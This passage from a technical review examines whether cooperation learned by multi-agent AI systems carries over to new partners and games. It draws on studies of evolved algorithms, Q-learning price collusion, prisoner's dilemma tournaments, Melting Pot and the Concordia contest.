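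The mismatch doesn't seem limited to the evolved rules. Given the reported number of deposits per agent, each deposit would have to add about 2.5 units under the evolved constitution and 2.2 under the "helpful, harmless, honest" one. The ranking of the constitutions may therefore be sound, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

Selection on lucky simulations is a smaller concern. Two of the ten simulations reported for the evolved constitution came from the search itself, but its average over all ten, 0.556, is only slightly below the 0.577 that it was selected on. Its lead over the other constitutions is much larger than that difference. But more simulations of the same game can't show whether the rules work elsewhere. The rules name the overseer, the resources and the deposit action, and Kumar and colleagues leave transfer to other environments for future work.

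### Searching for a learning algorithm

In a February 2026 study, Li and colleagues searched for algorithms that work out how to play, whereas the programs for Cleanup and the constitutions for a grid society tell agents how to behave. They used AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, selects a promising one, and has a language model (here Gemini 2.5 Pro) rewrite parts of it. Unlike Gallego, they tested their final algorithms on games they had not used to select them.

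The first search started from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information such as poker. The algorithm repeatedly plays against itself. At each decision, it calculates the regret of every action, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy, and adds it to a running total. In the next round, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. It finally outputs an average of the strategies from many rounds.

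AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the algorithm adds up regrets, how it turns them into a strategy, and how it averages the strategies. The search produced VAD-CFR, which makes several unusual changes. It increases each new positive regret by 10%. It also discounts old regrets, more strongly when recent ones have been large. In round 100 of a game where recent regrets have been small, it keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one, so an action that once did badly can soon be played again. It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average strategy.

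The second search rewrote part of policy-space response oracles, a method that builds a collection of strategies for each player. In every round, a component called the meta-solver sets each strategy's weight, and the algorithm then adds a new strategy that is a best reply to the weighted mixture. The winning version, SHOR-PSRO, blends a cautious way of setting the weights with one that favours the strongest strategies, and becomes more cautious over time.

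Both searches used four small training games:

- three-player Kuhn poker
- two-player Leduc poker
- Goofspiel, a bidding game, with four cards
- Liar's Dice with five-sided dice

The main tests used larger versions of the same games, and further tests added other games, including Colonel Blotto and Battleship. Li and colleagues report that VAD-CFR matched or beat the best existing methods in 10 of 11 games, and SHOR-PSRO did so in 8 of 11. In three-player Leduc poker, VAD-CFR reduced exploitability, the average gain from a perfect reply, to below 0.001, while most of the older methods levelled off at higher values.

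VAD-CFR fell short only in four-player Kuhn poker, which differs from a training game mainly by having one more player. An algorithm can evidently fall short even in a game that resembles a training game.

The number 500 may also be overfitted to the tests used in the search. Every test lasted 1,000 rounds, so VAD-CFR leaves exactly the first half out of its average strategy. The prompt did not tell the language model how long the tests were, but selection could still favour a number that suited them. If someone stopped the algorithm after 400 rounds, it would have no average strategy to return.

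The stripped-down solver described earlier, which did better only on new games, is VAD-CFR without the response to volatility and the 10% boost. It keeps the 500-round delay. Li and colleagues also found that removing several parts of SHOR-PSRO, including a diversity bonus and the gradual change in its settings, made little difference overall. A much simpler replacement was slightly worse on the training games and slightly better on the others.

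SHOR-PSRO uses one meta-solver to build its collection of strategies and another to choose the final mixture. Using the first for both jobs improved the results, most of all on the training games. The second meta-solver was therefore unnecessary, but it wasn't a case of overfitting, because it didn't help even on the games used for selection. The search kept it perhaps because it had never tried the simpler arrangement.

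The strongest evidence that the methods generalize comes from random games. Li and colleagues generated payoff tables for three to five players, with 1,000 games for each combination of player count and action count. SHOR-PSRO and its simple replacement both reached lower exploitability than the established methods. These tables have no cards, dice or bidding, so the advantage can't depend on the structure of the four training games.

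This evidence of generality comes only from competitive games. In the random games, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so no outcome is better for the group than any other. The search also rewarded only low exploitability. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, that score would select mutual defection, which has an exploitability of 0 because neither player can gain by switching. Mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 2 because either player could raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting.

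Repeating the game would remove this bias against cooperation but would not create a bias towards it. If the players are patient enough, a pair that plays tit-for-tat and a pair that always defects both have an exploitability of 0, although the tit-for-tat pair earns three times as much. Li and colleagues leave the search for cooperative mechanisms to future work. That search would need a score that distinguishes between these two pairs.

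## Does the cooperation survive a change of partner?

A cleaning rota or a written constitution works well when every agent in the group follows it. Agents from another group may have learned to cooperate by different rules, and cooperation can fail when the two groups meet, even if each group's rules sustain it among its own members. A search that scores agents only with their training partners can't detect this failure.

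### Same price, different conventions

Suppose two sellers can each charge 1, 2 or 3, and their joint profit is highest when both charge 3. Each seller's agent remembers both prices from the last round. One training run produced a pair of agents that follow convention A, and another produced a pair that follow convention B.

| Prices in the last round | Convention A charges | Convention B charges |
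|---|---|---|
| Both 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Different prices | 1 | 2 |

If one agent in the first pair cuts its price from 3 to 2, both charge 1 in the next round and 3 in the round after that. The second pair recovers just as quickly, but its agents punish with a price of 2. Each pair gets back to 3 within two rounds from any of the nine combinations of prices.

When an agent from the first run plays one from the second, they stay at 3 if both start there. From the other eight combinations of starting prices, the first agent ends up charging 1 and the second 2. They stay at these prices forever, because each would return to 3 only after both had charged its own punishment price, which never happens.

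A common way to measure this kind of failure comes from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the same training run with different random seeds, then let the first player from each run play with the second player from every run. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from separate runs, the proportional loss is

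(D − O) / D

In a game where agents earn points by tagging each other with a light beam, the loss was 34% on a small map that they could see almost completely and 72% on a larger map where they saw less. Training against mixtures of strategies reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15%.

In a version of Gathering without tagging, the loss was only 0.3%, presumably because the players did not need to coordinate. A small loss is therefore evidence of robust cooperation only if success in the game depends on what the partner does.

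### Price-setters meet a stranger

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) applied this kind of test to Q-learners that set prices for two competing sellers. Each agent could choose from 20 prices and remembered both sellers' last prices, so it could face 400 situations. The learning rate was 0.15, and exploration decreased over time. Training normally ended once neither agent's preferred action had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took over two million rounds on average.

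The two sellers in a training run had the same production cost, which varied from 1.0 to 1.7 across eight versions of the market. Product quality rose with cost, so the competitive and monopoly profits were the same in every version and only the prices differed. Over 250 runs per version, the average collusion index in training ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, where 1 means monopoly profits.

They then froze the agents' tables and paired agents from separate runs in an identical market, starting from random prices. Average profits fell to about the competitive level. Profits did not recover even when the agents played until their prices settled again.

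Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents had overfitted to their partners. Two pairs trained in identical markets and settled on the same high price, but they responded to a forced price cut with different sequences of prices. When the researchers combined agents from different pairs, the new pairs could end up at several different prices, depending on where they started.

In another test, the new partner also had a different cost from the training partner. The index was 72% lower on average than in training. Surprisingly, this fall was smaller than in the identical market, where the agents lost nearly all their collusive profit. The remaining profit went mostly to the seller with the lower cost and may not reflect collusion, because nearly all the available prices were above the competitive price for a low-cost seller. Two such sellers could earn more than the competitive profit even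 by choosing prices at random.

Collusion largely recovered when the agents kept learning with their new partners, even without exploring. Eschenbaum and colleagues think this would take too long in a real market. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which collusion returned after roughly 40,000 rounds, which is four weeks if sellers change prices every minute and more than four years if they change them every hour. Luo and colleagues' own pretrained agents did better with unfamiliar partners, but designers in that study could choose strategies and learning rates suited to adapting quickly.

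*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, October 2026) reported a larger test with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and 15 prices. Its index, which compares prices instead of profits, averaged 0.669 for agents with their training partners and 0.134 over 2,000 random re-pairings.

The result was almost the same, 0.138, when they re-paired only agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price. Two such agents should stay at that price if they start there. But the average covers all 225 possible combinations of starting prices, and from most of them the agents evidently did not return to that price, because they had not learned a shared way of doing so.

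### Did the original partners reciprocate?

An agent that fails with strangers could still have a sound strategy of punishment and forgiveness with its own partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one agent to cut its price for a round, its training partner cut its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. Prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs. But in 960 pairs, the partner also cut its price when they forced the agent to raise its price, much as Grondin and colleagues' pricing agents did.

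In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore argue that this recovery is poor evidence of punishment. It doesn't rule punishment out, though. Agents that follow convention A in the example also answer a price rise with a price of 1 and return to 3 from any combination of prices, but their response could still deter undercutting if a round at 1 is costly enough.

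A better test is whether cheating pays. Forcing an agent to cut its price for one round lowered its discounted profit in 92% of pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable reply to each frozen partner, accounting for all of that partner's later responses. This reply raised profits by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing such a reply. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, the average gain was still 10.4%.

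The agents therefore deterred a single price cut followed by a return to normal, but usually not a better-planned deviation from the high prices. Prices stayed high because the agents had mostly stopped exploring and neither tried the profitable alternatives.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the agents against a grim-trigger partner that started at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the agents undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation. This test is less conclusive about reciprocity between training partners, because the grim-trigger partner was new to the agents and may have started at a price they rarely encountered late in training.

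### Agents that cannot see their rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues tried to make collusion more robust by letting each agent see only its own last price. This reduced the number of situations an agent could distinguish from 400 to 20 and prevented agents from fitting their behaviour to the details of a partner's responses. Agents still learned to keep prices high in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs. When paired with a new partner from another run, they earned almost the same profits as in training.

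Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest another reason why a smaller table might help. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, even for agents with their original partners. With more situations to learn about, an agent gets less practice in each.

A frozen agent that sees only its own last price cannot reciprocate by punishing a rival that undercuts it or rewarding one that stops. It repeats the same price or cycle of prices whatever its rival does. The high prices carry over to new partners because those partners also ignore what their rival charges.

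This makes the remedy robust to a change of partner but not to a change of design. A rival designer could work out the most profitable reply to the fixed pattern and use it without fear of retaliation. If the agents keep learning, lower profits can eventually change their prices, but this response is slow and indirect. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' tests, the restricted agents earned less when they kept learning than when their strategies were fixed.

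Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for companies coordinating the design of their algorithms, including what the algorithms can observe. Each company could then train its agent separately. This resembles the orchestration that Carissimo and colleagues describe, though the companies would need to agree only on a general approach.

### Training against a crowd

A search can also use many different partners from the start. Researchers have compared strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in computer tournaments since Robert Axelrod held the first ones around 1980. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) used opponents from a public library of more than 170 strategies, including classic ones and earlier tournament winners.

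Harper and colleagues trained several kinds of strategy:

- lookup tables, which list a move for each combination of recent and opening moves
- finite state machines, which switch between a few internal states according to the opponent's last move
- hidden Markov models, which do the same with random transitions
- small neural networks, which receive a summary of the match so far

They also trained versions of the lookup table that gave probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves. For most types, an evolutionary search ran for 500 generations, keeping the ten best of 40 candidates in each generation and varying them. The main score was a candidate's average payoff against the library.

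Harper and colleagues tested 176 strategies in a tournament with the usual payoffs and 200-round matches, which they ran 50,000 times. The top 11 strategies by median score were all trained. They never defected first, cooperated fully with the other leading strategies, retaliated quickly against defectors and exploited some of the weaker entrants.

The ranking changed in a second tournament, where each move had a 5% chance of being flipped by accident. The best strategy was DBS, which a person had designed to handle such errors by building a model of its opponent.

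| Strategy | Rank without noise | Average payoff | Rank with noise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, trained without noise | 1st | 2.955 | Below 15th | |
| State machine, trained without noise | 3rd | 2.952 | 10th | 2.375 |
| State machine, trained with noise | 5th | 2.919 | 3rd | 2.515 |
| Neural network, trained with noise | 11th | 2.864 | 2nd | 2.534 |
| DBS | 12th | 2.857 | 1st | 2.573 |

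The best lookup table relied on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Noise can make these moves misleading, and Harper and colleagues think that is why lookup tables did worse in noisy games than state machines and neural networks did. Training with noise helped two of these strategies a great deal, though they did slightly worse in the tournament without noise.

A win in this tournament shows that a strategy can handle a wide variety of known opponents, which is much more than self-play can show. But the trained strategies competed largely against opponents they had trained with. The test was partly new, because the version of the library used for most of the training lacked DBS and several other strategies. Harper and colleagues did not test the winners against opponents designed to exploit them or with other payoffs. They note that the best parameters depend on the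 pool of opponents.

Even the simplest trained strategies depend on their training partners. Training a fixed strategy with a memory of one round against the library produced grim trigger. Q-learners playing each other tend towards win-stay, lose-shift instead, which recovers from accidental defections but does badly against a steady defector.

Changing the score used in training also changed how the strategies treated strangers. Harper and colleagues trained some strategies to take over a population in which successful strategies replace others. Two of them learned a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that lets a strategy recognise its own kind. Cooperation that depends on a handshake ends when the partner doesn't use the same one. According to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), a team from Southampton University won an anniversary tournament in 2004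 by using handshakes, which critics thought broke the spirit of the game because the two prisoners are not supposed to communicate.

The 2020 study widened the test to 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments, including some with noise and some in which matches ended at random. This guards against drawing conclusions from a single type of tournament, but every tournament used the same game.

### The Melting Pot test

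Melting Pot, a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind, uses held-out partners in games on a grid (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). Each test combines a game, with its map and rules, and a group of co-players. Researchers may train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but the agents meet the held-out co-players only during the test, when the agents' network weights can't change.

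Most of the held-out co-players were also trained with reinforcement learning, using special rewards that give them particular habits. One co-player in Cleanup, for example, cleans only if others do. The tests have two main modes. In resident mode, the agents being tested are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar co-players. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to the co-players' conventions. The main score is the average reward of the agents being tested, which leaves out how the co-players fare.

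A third kind of test fills every place in the game with copies of one trained agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. In a game about running chemical reactions, some groups did well together, but their members did badly in this test because they had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work. Gallego's programs for Cleanup avoid this problem by giving each copy a number and a job, but an outside agent that ignored the numbers could leave a job undone.

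Leibo and colleagues trained groups of agents in 21 games and tested them in about 85 scenarios. They compared selfish agents, which learned from their own rewards, with prosocial agents, which learned from the group's average reward. In grid versions of the Stag Hunt and of the Bach or Stravinsky game, two types of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar partners, these prosocial agents' scores fell closer to those of agents that moved at random. They had met only cooperative partners in training, so they had not learned to protect themselves from defectors.

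Selfish agents did better on average across all the games, but not in Cleanup, where only prosocial agents did clearly better than random ones. The held-out co-players also usually earned more with prosocial agents. A search that maximised the main score would not account for this benefit.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Standard learning methods still scored close to random in several groups of games, including the cooperative cooking games. In one cooking scenario, an agent acting at random did better than all the trained agents. The held-out co-players were competent cooks, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered.

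Small differences in average Melting Pot score are weak evidence that one learning method is more cooperative than another. Melting Pot rescales each result so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the Coin Game, random agents did so badly that all the trained agents appeared to do well, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate. The ranking of learning methods also changed between the two versions of Melting Pot, probably because of a change in how two of the methods scaled rewards.

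### Contests with held-out partners

In a later Melting Pot contest, 23 outside teams submitted agents for 51 held-out scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed whether the best entries were also the most cooperative.

The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely each entry was to have each ability, and how well it did when a scenario required none of them. The high-scoring entries stood out most in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better at reciprocity and following conventions. According to the organisers, the winning team had written rules by hand for particular games.

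Hand-written rules are a sensible response to the Melting Pot protocol, because teams know the games in advance and only the co-players are new. They show that an entry can win without a general ability to cooperate. The ability estimates are rougher, because some abilities mattered in only a few scenarios and Tešić and colleagues kept only seven of the 16 labels, partly because they dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores. They also left some entries out of the comparison because the model predicted their results poorly.

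A similar 2024 contest for language-model agents used Concordia, a simulator in which agents act and talk in ordinary language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report results for 25 teams in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The five settings included haggling over prices, organising a strike, and persuading friends to go to the same pub. Every team used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote the code that managed the model's memory and instructions.

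The agents averaged 0.426 in the held-out scenarios, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. The agents had particular trouble persuading others, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios. However, the evaluation changed the time, the place and the number of players as well as the co-players, so we can't attribute the drop to unfamiliar partners alone. Eschenbaum and colleagues isolated the effect of unfamiliar partners much better by re-pairing agents in an otherwise identical market. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well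 current language models cooperate with strangers.

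## Does a method tuned on one game work in another?

Changing the game can do more damage than pairing agents with new partners in the same game, because behaviour that counts as cooperation in one game may be a mistake in another.

A learning rule that locks in mutual cooperation can be optimal in one prisoner's dilemma and fall short in another. In the usual game, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 each per round, while two who take turns defecting average only 2.5, so a search in this game would correctly select steady cooperation. If the temptation payoff T rises to 8, taking turns averages 4, because each player receives 8 in one round and 0 in the next. Steady cooperation still earns 3, so the same rule now misses a quarter of the available reward.

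The new game is still a social dilemma in the ordinary sense. The only condition it doesn't meet is Leibo and colleagues' extra requirement that 2R exceed T + S.

Forgiving an occasional defection can protect cooperation in the first game but hurt both players in the second. Two tit-for-tat players start alternating after a single accidental defection, since each copies the other's last move. In the first game, this alternation lowers each player's score by half a point per round, so forgiveness helps. In the second, forgiveness would end the alternation and lower each player's score by a full point per round.

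The new game also changes how patient the players must be. If they punish any departure with permanent defection, the discount factor γ needed for steady cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Taking turns only requires γ to exceed 1/7, because a player whose turn it is to cooperate expects 8γ/(1 − γ²) from continuing and 1/(1 − γ) from defecting. An agent with γ = 0.65 could not sustain steady cooperation in the new game, but it could sustain taking turns, which is the better arrangement.

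If two copies of a deterministic strategy open with the same move, they will make the same move in every later round, so they can never take turns. They need randomness, or a label such as an agent's number, to determine who goes first. A search over deterministic strategies in self-play could therefore miss the best outcome however long it ran.

### What else can change

Subtracting 3 from every payoff in a game turns payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 into 0, −1, −2 and −3. This makes no difference to a perfectly rational player, but it changes how a Q-learner behaves if its table starts at zero. With the original payoffs, any action that earns something gets a higher value than the untried one, so the agent tends to repeat it. With the reduced payoffs, almost every action gets a value below zero, so the agent keeps trying the alternative. A starting table tuned on one version is therefore a poor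 choice for the other.

The order of the payoffs determines what punishment achieves. In Chicken, S exceeds P, so an agent that answers defection with defection hurts itself as well as its co-player. In a Stag Hunt, R exceeds T, so nobody is tempted to leave mutual cooperation, and the difficulty is trusting the co-player to cooperate. Small changes in the payoffs can matter even when their order stays the same. For example, raising T from 4 to 5 prevented learners with γ = 0.8 from reaching win-stay, lose-shift.

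Adding players makes reciprocity less precise. In a group of ten, an agent that stops contributing because one member shirked also hurts the eight others who contributed. If they stop contributing too, one shirker can end cooperation in the whole group. Tit-for-tat doesn't specify what to do here, and a designer who extends it has to choose how many defections the agent should tolerate.

Agents may also have less information in a new game. To play tit-for-tat, an agent must know its co-player's last move. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, it can infer that move from its own move and payoff, because all four payoffs differ. In a game where two outcomes give the agent the same payoff, it may be unable to tell whether its co-player cooperated.

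### A cross-game test

To measure how well tuning on one game carries over to others, a researcher can tune the method separately on each of several games and test every tuned version on all of them. Let M(i, j) be the score in game j of the version tuned on game i. For simplicity, suppose the search can choose only between steady cooperation and taking turns, and each tuned version plays a copy of itself.

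| Tuned on (T, R, P, S) | Score in usual dilemma | Score in Stag Hunt | Score in turn-taking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt (3, 4, 1, 0) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Turn-taking game (8, 3, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The useful comparison runs down each column, between the off-diagonal scores and the score of the version tuned on the test game itself. Comparing along a row would be misleading. The version tuned on the usual dilemma earns more in the Stag Hunt than at home, but only because the Stag Hunt pays more. To compare losses between games, divide each by what tuning could have gained over mutual defection:

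loss = [M(j, j) − M(i, j)] / [M(j, j) − P]

Here P is the mutual-defection payoff in the test game j. A method tuned on the turn-taking game loses a quarter of the possible gain in the usual dilemma and 83% in the Stag Hunt. A method tuned on the usual dilemma loses a third in the turn-taking game but nothing in the Stag Hunt, so a researcher who tested only that last pair would conclude that the method transfers perfectly.

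Lee and colleagues filled in part of such a table by comparing transferred and retrained versions of DUOS, but an inability to take turns would not have shown up in either of their test games.

A fair test needs the same tuning budget for every game and fresh random seeds for all the final scores. Without fresh seeds, selection would inflate each method's score on the game it was tuned on. The co-players' algorithms should also stay the same across games, or their effect could be mistaken for the effect of the game. Testing across games adds little computation. Tuning on ten games with 1,000 settings and 40 runs per setting takes 400,000 runs, and testing the ten winners on all ten games takes another 4,000.

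Many studies instead rank methods on a fixed suite of games and average the ranks. In the example, steady cooperation comes first in two games and second in one, for an average rank of 1.33, while taking turns averages 1.67. With nine games that favour steady cooperation and one that favours taking turns, the averages would be 1.1 and 1.9, though neither method has changed. Average ranks can help someone choose a method for that mix of games, but they don't measure how much a method loses when its designer tuned it on the wrong game. They also ignore the size of each difference, and a method can rank first in a game where every method failed.

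### Crandall's repeated games

Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich's *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* (2011) is an early example of testing learning algorithms on many repeated games. It compared 11 algorithms in 12 well-known two-player games and 600 randomly generated ones. The agents saw only their own actions and payoffs. In the well-known games, each algorithm played itself and all the others for 300,000 rounds, with 50 trials per pairing.

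An algorithm picked for its performance in one game could have been a poor choice for the rest. The table shows the winners of five of the 12 games and how they did overall. Payoffs in all the games ranged from 0 to 1.

| Game used to choose | Winning algorithm | Average payoff over all 12 games | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-interest game | Exp3 | 0.540 | 10th of 11 |
| Battle of the Sexes | GIGA-WoLF | 0.552 | 8th |
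| Stag Hunt | QL-OP | 0.597 | 3rd |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S-alg(2) | 0.598 | 2nd |
| Offset Game | R-lopars | 0.633 | 1st |

Exp3 and GIGA-WoLF gradually shift probability towards actions with high payoffs, without conditioning on what happened in the last round. S-alg(2) repeats an action while its average payoff meets an aspiration level that starts high. QL-OP is a Q-learner that starts with high Q-values and remembers its own last action.

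R-lopars, the new algorithm in the study, is also a Q-learner, with two features that help it cope with different games. It plays randomly for the first 50 to 100 rounds to find the highest payoff it can get, then sets every table entry to the value of receiving that payoff forever, so its starting values adjust to each game's payoffs. It also remembers its last action and last reward, which together often reveal what the co-player did. R-lopars finished in the top two in seven of the 12 games and had the highest average payoff in all three groups of random games.

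Nobody could have designed the algorithm around the random games, so they are stronger evidence than the famous ones. But its lead in them was modest. In those with partly conflicting interests, it averaged 0.847, compared with 0.811 for QL-OP.

The top three algorithms were nearly tied in the prisoner's dilemma, with averages of 0.361, 0.360 and 0.358. Mutual defection pays 0.20 in that game and mutual cooperation pays 0.60. The Offset Game is closer to the turn-taking example. A player gets 1 if it claims the prize while the other yields, and 0 otherwise, so perfect turn-taking would give each player an average of 0.5. R-lopars won with only 0.244, slightly less than the 0.25 that two players would average by tossing coins, so a ranking alone would hide how badly all the algorithms did. A player that yields gets 0 whatever the other does, so it can't tell from its payoff whether the other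 claimed the prize.

Crandall and colleagues also ran the tournaments with a fast and a slow version of every algorithm. The learning rate had a slight effect in some games, but neither speed was better overall. When the games are this varied, a setting's benefit in one game can be offset by losses in others when the results are averaged.

### Language-model agents in new versions of a game

The Concordia contest, which tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners, also changed the settings. Smith and colleagues built all its scenarios from five situations with elements of a social dilemma. Three were the haggling, strike and pub settings described earlier. The other two were a reality show, in which contestants talked and then played rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt, and a negotiation between two villages that needed an alliance against raiders.

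Teams spent two months developing their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out ones. The organisers wanted scenarios in which an agent could score well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, but they also included some uncooperative co-players to see whether agents could protect themselves. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

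Scores varied widely between scenarios around the mean of 0.426. In several scenarios the agents averaged more than half of the highest possible score, and in one they came close to 90%. As in the Melting Pot contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills it required. The labels for negotiation, coordination, persuasion and the other skills described earlier as weaknesses each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

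The labels can't fully separate a difficult skill from a difficult game. In the published list of situations, only the reality show requires following conventions, only the pub game requires coordination, and every situation except haggling requires persuasion. An agent that did badly in the pub game for some other reason would still appear poor at coordination. Testing each skill in more situations would make these estimates more convincing.

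The results also depended on how the organisers combined the scenarios into a ranking. Five ranking methods placed the eventual winner anywhere from second to 13th in the main evaluation. Another entry led the main evaluation on Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses between pairs of agents, but had the lowest rating in a final round between the top five entries and a baseline agent. The final round also changed the co-players, so the ranking method alone doesn't explain this reversal.

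The contest used the same five situations for development and evaluation, so it tested new versions of familiar games more than new games. This makes the reported drop in evaluation scores more worrying, because a new kind of dilemma could be even harder.

### Training on many environments

If tuning on one game produces a specialist, an obvious remedy is to train on many. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using agents that always share the same reward. Each agent trained only with a copy of itself, but the game's layout changed between episodes.

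The first game had two agents and two target squares on a small grid, and the agents earned points when they stood on different targets. Agents that trained on one fixed layout learned a convention about who goes where, so they failed with partners that had learned the opposite one. Agents that trained on random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on that fixed layout, which they had never seen. A perfect partner would have scored 0.955.

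The advantage shrank when there were more ways to succeed. In a version with a second pair of targets, where agents could earn points at either pair, agents trained on random layouts scored 0.404 with new partners, compared with 0.251 for agents trained with a varied population on the test layout. Repeated dilemmas usually have many equilibria, so this lower score is more relevant to them than the near-perfect result in the simpler game.

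Jha and colleagues then tested agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Their program could generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Two established methods train agents in a single kitchen to work with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained this way scored zero on 100 new kitchens because they had learned sequences of moves for the kitchen they trained in. Agents trained across many kitchens could still cook with new partners. All methods used the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

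*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) found that varied environments can't always replace varied partners, although the earlier results seem to suggest they can. In the study's foraging game, both agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. The researchers changed the partner, the goal locations, both or neither. Agents trained in one environment failed when the goals moved. Self-play across many environments solved that problem, but agents trained this way did worse with new partners. When the partner and environment were both new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with CECP, the study's own method.

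CECP first trains several agents separately by self-play across many environments. It then trains a new agent with copies of them saved early, midway and late in training, so the new agent meets different conventions and skill levels. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves. Without this prediction task, it cooperated less well with unfamiliar agents. In Overcooked games with 73 human participants, CECP also outscored the earlier method.

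Adding variety does not automatically help. Jha and colleagues had trained agents in many kitchens with partners that often acted at random. These agents scored 28 on the five standard kitchens, all new to them, compared with 131 for agents trained with ordinary copies of themselves. Jha and colleagues suspect that the combination needed a larger network and longer training. CECP's partners were also more useful to learn from, because they mostly followed a plan of their own.

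Some of this should carry over to social dilemmas. An agent trained on only one game can't learn which features of its behaviour matter in others, and testing new games and new partners separately can miss failures that occur when both change. But in these cooking and foraging tasks, nobody gains by exploiting a partner. If cooperation fails, the partner has misunderstood or lacks skill, and accommodating them usually helps. People rated Jha and colleagues' agents as adaptable and rarely collided with them, but in Chicken, an agent that always swerved would teach others to drive straight at it.

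The environments also all had the same rules and rewards, and differed only in where things started. This is like changing the map in Cleanup rather than raising the payoff T from 5 to 8. To prepare agents for a range of dilemmas, a designer would have to vary the payoffs as well and include partners that defect, exploit and retaliate. The designer could then test the agents on a whole class of games left out of training, such as those where taking turns is best.

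### General mechanisms and particular knowledge

Searches for single-agent learning rules provide more evidence that variety helps. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, which searches for an update rule as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS, but for agents that learn alone. According to a summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), its Disco57 rule did better than earlier hand-designed rules on Atari games and also worked on three other sets of games that the search had not used. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of training environments and was stronger still.

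Training on varied games makes a search less likely to select a learning rule that works in only one of them, because a trick that suits one game will lower the score in others. The same reasoning applies to social dilemmas. However, an Atari game doesn't adapt to how the player learns, so DiscoRL's success can't show that a learning rule would shape or cooperate with another learner.

Some knowledge has to be specific to a game, though, such as what a good chess position looks like. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, September 2026), from the team that discovered VAD-CFR, therefore divides a game-playing program into two parts. One is a general search mechanism, which determines which moves to explore and how to use the results. The other contains knowledge about a particular game, such as which moves look promising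 and how good a position is. Language models evolve the two parts separately.

The division prevents a weak search mechanism from looking good because it came with excellent knowledge of one game. To score a mechanism, Li and colleagues compare it with a standard one that has the same knowledge:

improvement = (new payoff − standard payoff) / (highest possible payoff − standard payoff)

If the highest possible payoff is 1 and the standard mechanism earns 0.6, a mechanism that earns 0.8 has closed half the gap. This fraction would be the same if every payoff were 100 times larger, so games with large payoffs don't dominate the search. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the highest possible payoff is T, which a player gets only by exploiting a cooperator, so a search for cooperation would need a different upper limit, such as the highest total payoff for the group.

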